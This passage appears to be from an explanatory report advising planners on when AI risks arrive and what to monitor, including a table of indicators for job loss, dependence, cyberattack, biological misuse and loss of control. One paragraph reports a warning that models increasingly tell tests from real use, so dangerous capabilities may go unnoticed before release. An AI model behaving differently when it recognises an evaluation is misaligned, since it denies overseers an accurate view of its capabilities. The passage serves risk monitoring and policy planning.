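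Delaying release postpones misuse only if rivals need to learn from the released model. If they would have reached the same capability anyway, the October 2028 date barely changes. A delay also gives the developer sole access to the model for longer, so it may increase the risk of loss of control while reducing other risks. If AI speeds its own deployment, as *AI 2027* predicts, the gap between the first and last dates shrinks but does not disappear.

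The thresholds are simplifications. Misuse could start with the public version in April if its safeguards are weak, or earlier if someone steals the model. Job losses could hit one occupation hard well before 30% of firms adopt. A single supplier to many hospitals could by itself create a dangerous dependence.

Uncertainty also grows with each step. Suppose the standard deviation is two years for the capability date and three years for the time adoption takes. If the two errors are independent, the standard deviation for the adoption date is √(2² + 3²), or 3.6 years. The extra lag before open release might be uncertain by only three months, so the standard deviation for the release date stays close to two years. Better adoption forecasts would therefore not improve the dates for misuse or loss of control.

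### What a planner should monitor

In *AI as Normal Technology*, slides for the World Bank, Narayanan assigns a different measure to each stage: benchmarks for AI methods, trials with real users for products, surveys for early adoption, and economic data for later changes. A planner can do the same for each risk.

| Risk | What to monitor |
|---|---|
| Job loss | Hours of AI use, tasks done without human help, and hiring and pay in the occupations most affected |
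| Dependence and failures in critical services | How many services rely on the same model, and whether they can run without it |
| Cyberattack | Tests with safeguards off, the lag of downloadable models, the number of exploited flaws and the time organisations take to fix them |
| Biological misuse | Trials with novices, repeated for new models, and how well suppliers screen orders |
| Loss of control and AI-driven research | The share of research AI does, how long it works without review, and how far internal models are ahead of public ones |

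Governments can wait for economic data before deciding how much to spend in response to job losses, but they have to start preparing programmes earlier. Sarma and colleagues point out that new unemployment insurance and retraining programmes take years of legislative and administrative work. If a programme takes three years to set up and job losses become visible two years before they peak, a government that waits until they are visible will have its programme ready a year after the peak.

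For misuse, they recommend acting on demonstrated capability before release and assuming the shorter of the plausible timelines. This makes sense because evaluation teams and screening systems cost little compared with the damage from a successful attack. But Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release. A planner should also check whether a model behaves differently when it appears to recognise a test.

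Loss of control is the hardest risk to monitor because developers hold most of the evidence. Sarma and colleagues suggest that once AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks, or does more than half of AI research, any plan that assumes slow progress should be revisited. They advise against tying automatic responses to these thresholds, since AI has already passed several striking milestones without much change in policy. A planner can still commit in advance to a review, but she would need the figures, and a company may not want to be the first to publish them if they would help its rivals or invite regulation. Sarma and colleagues propose common reporting formats and agreements, brokered by industry or government, under which companies would share the data with regulators or trusted evaluators.
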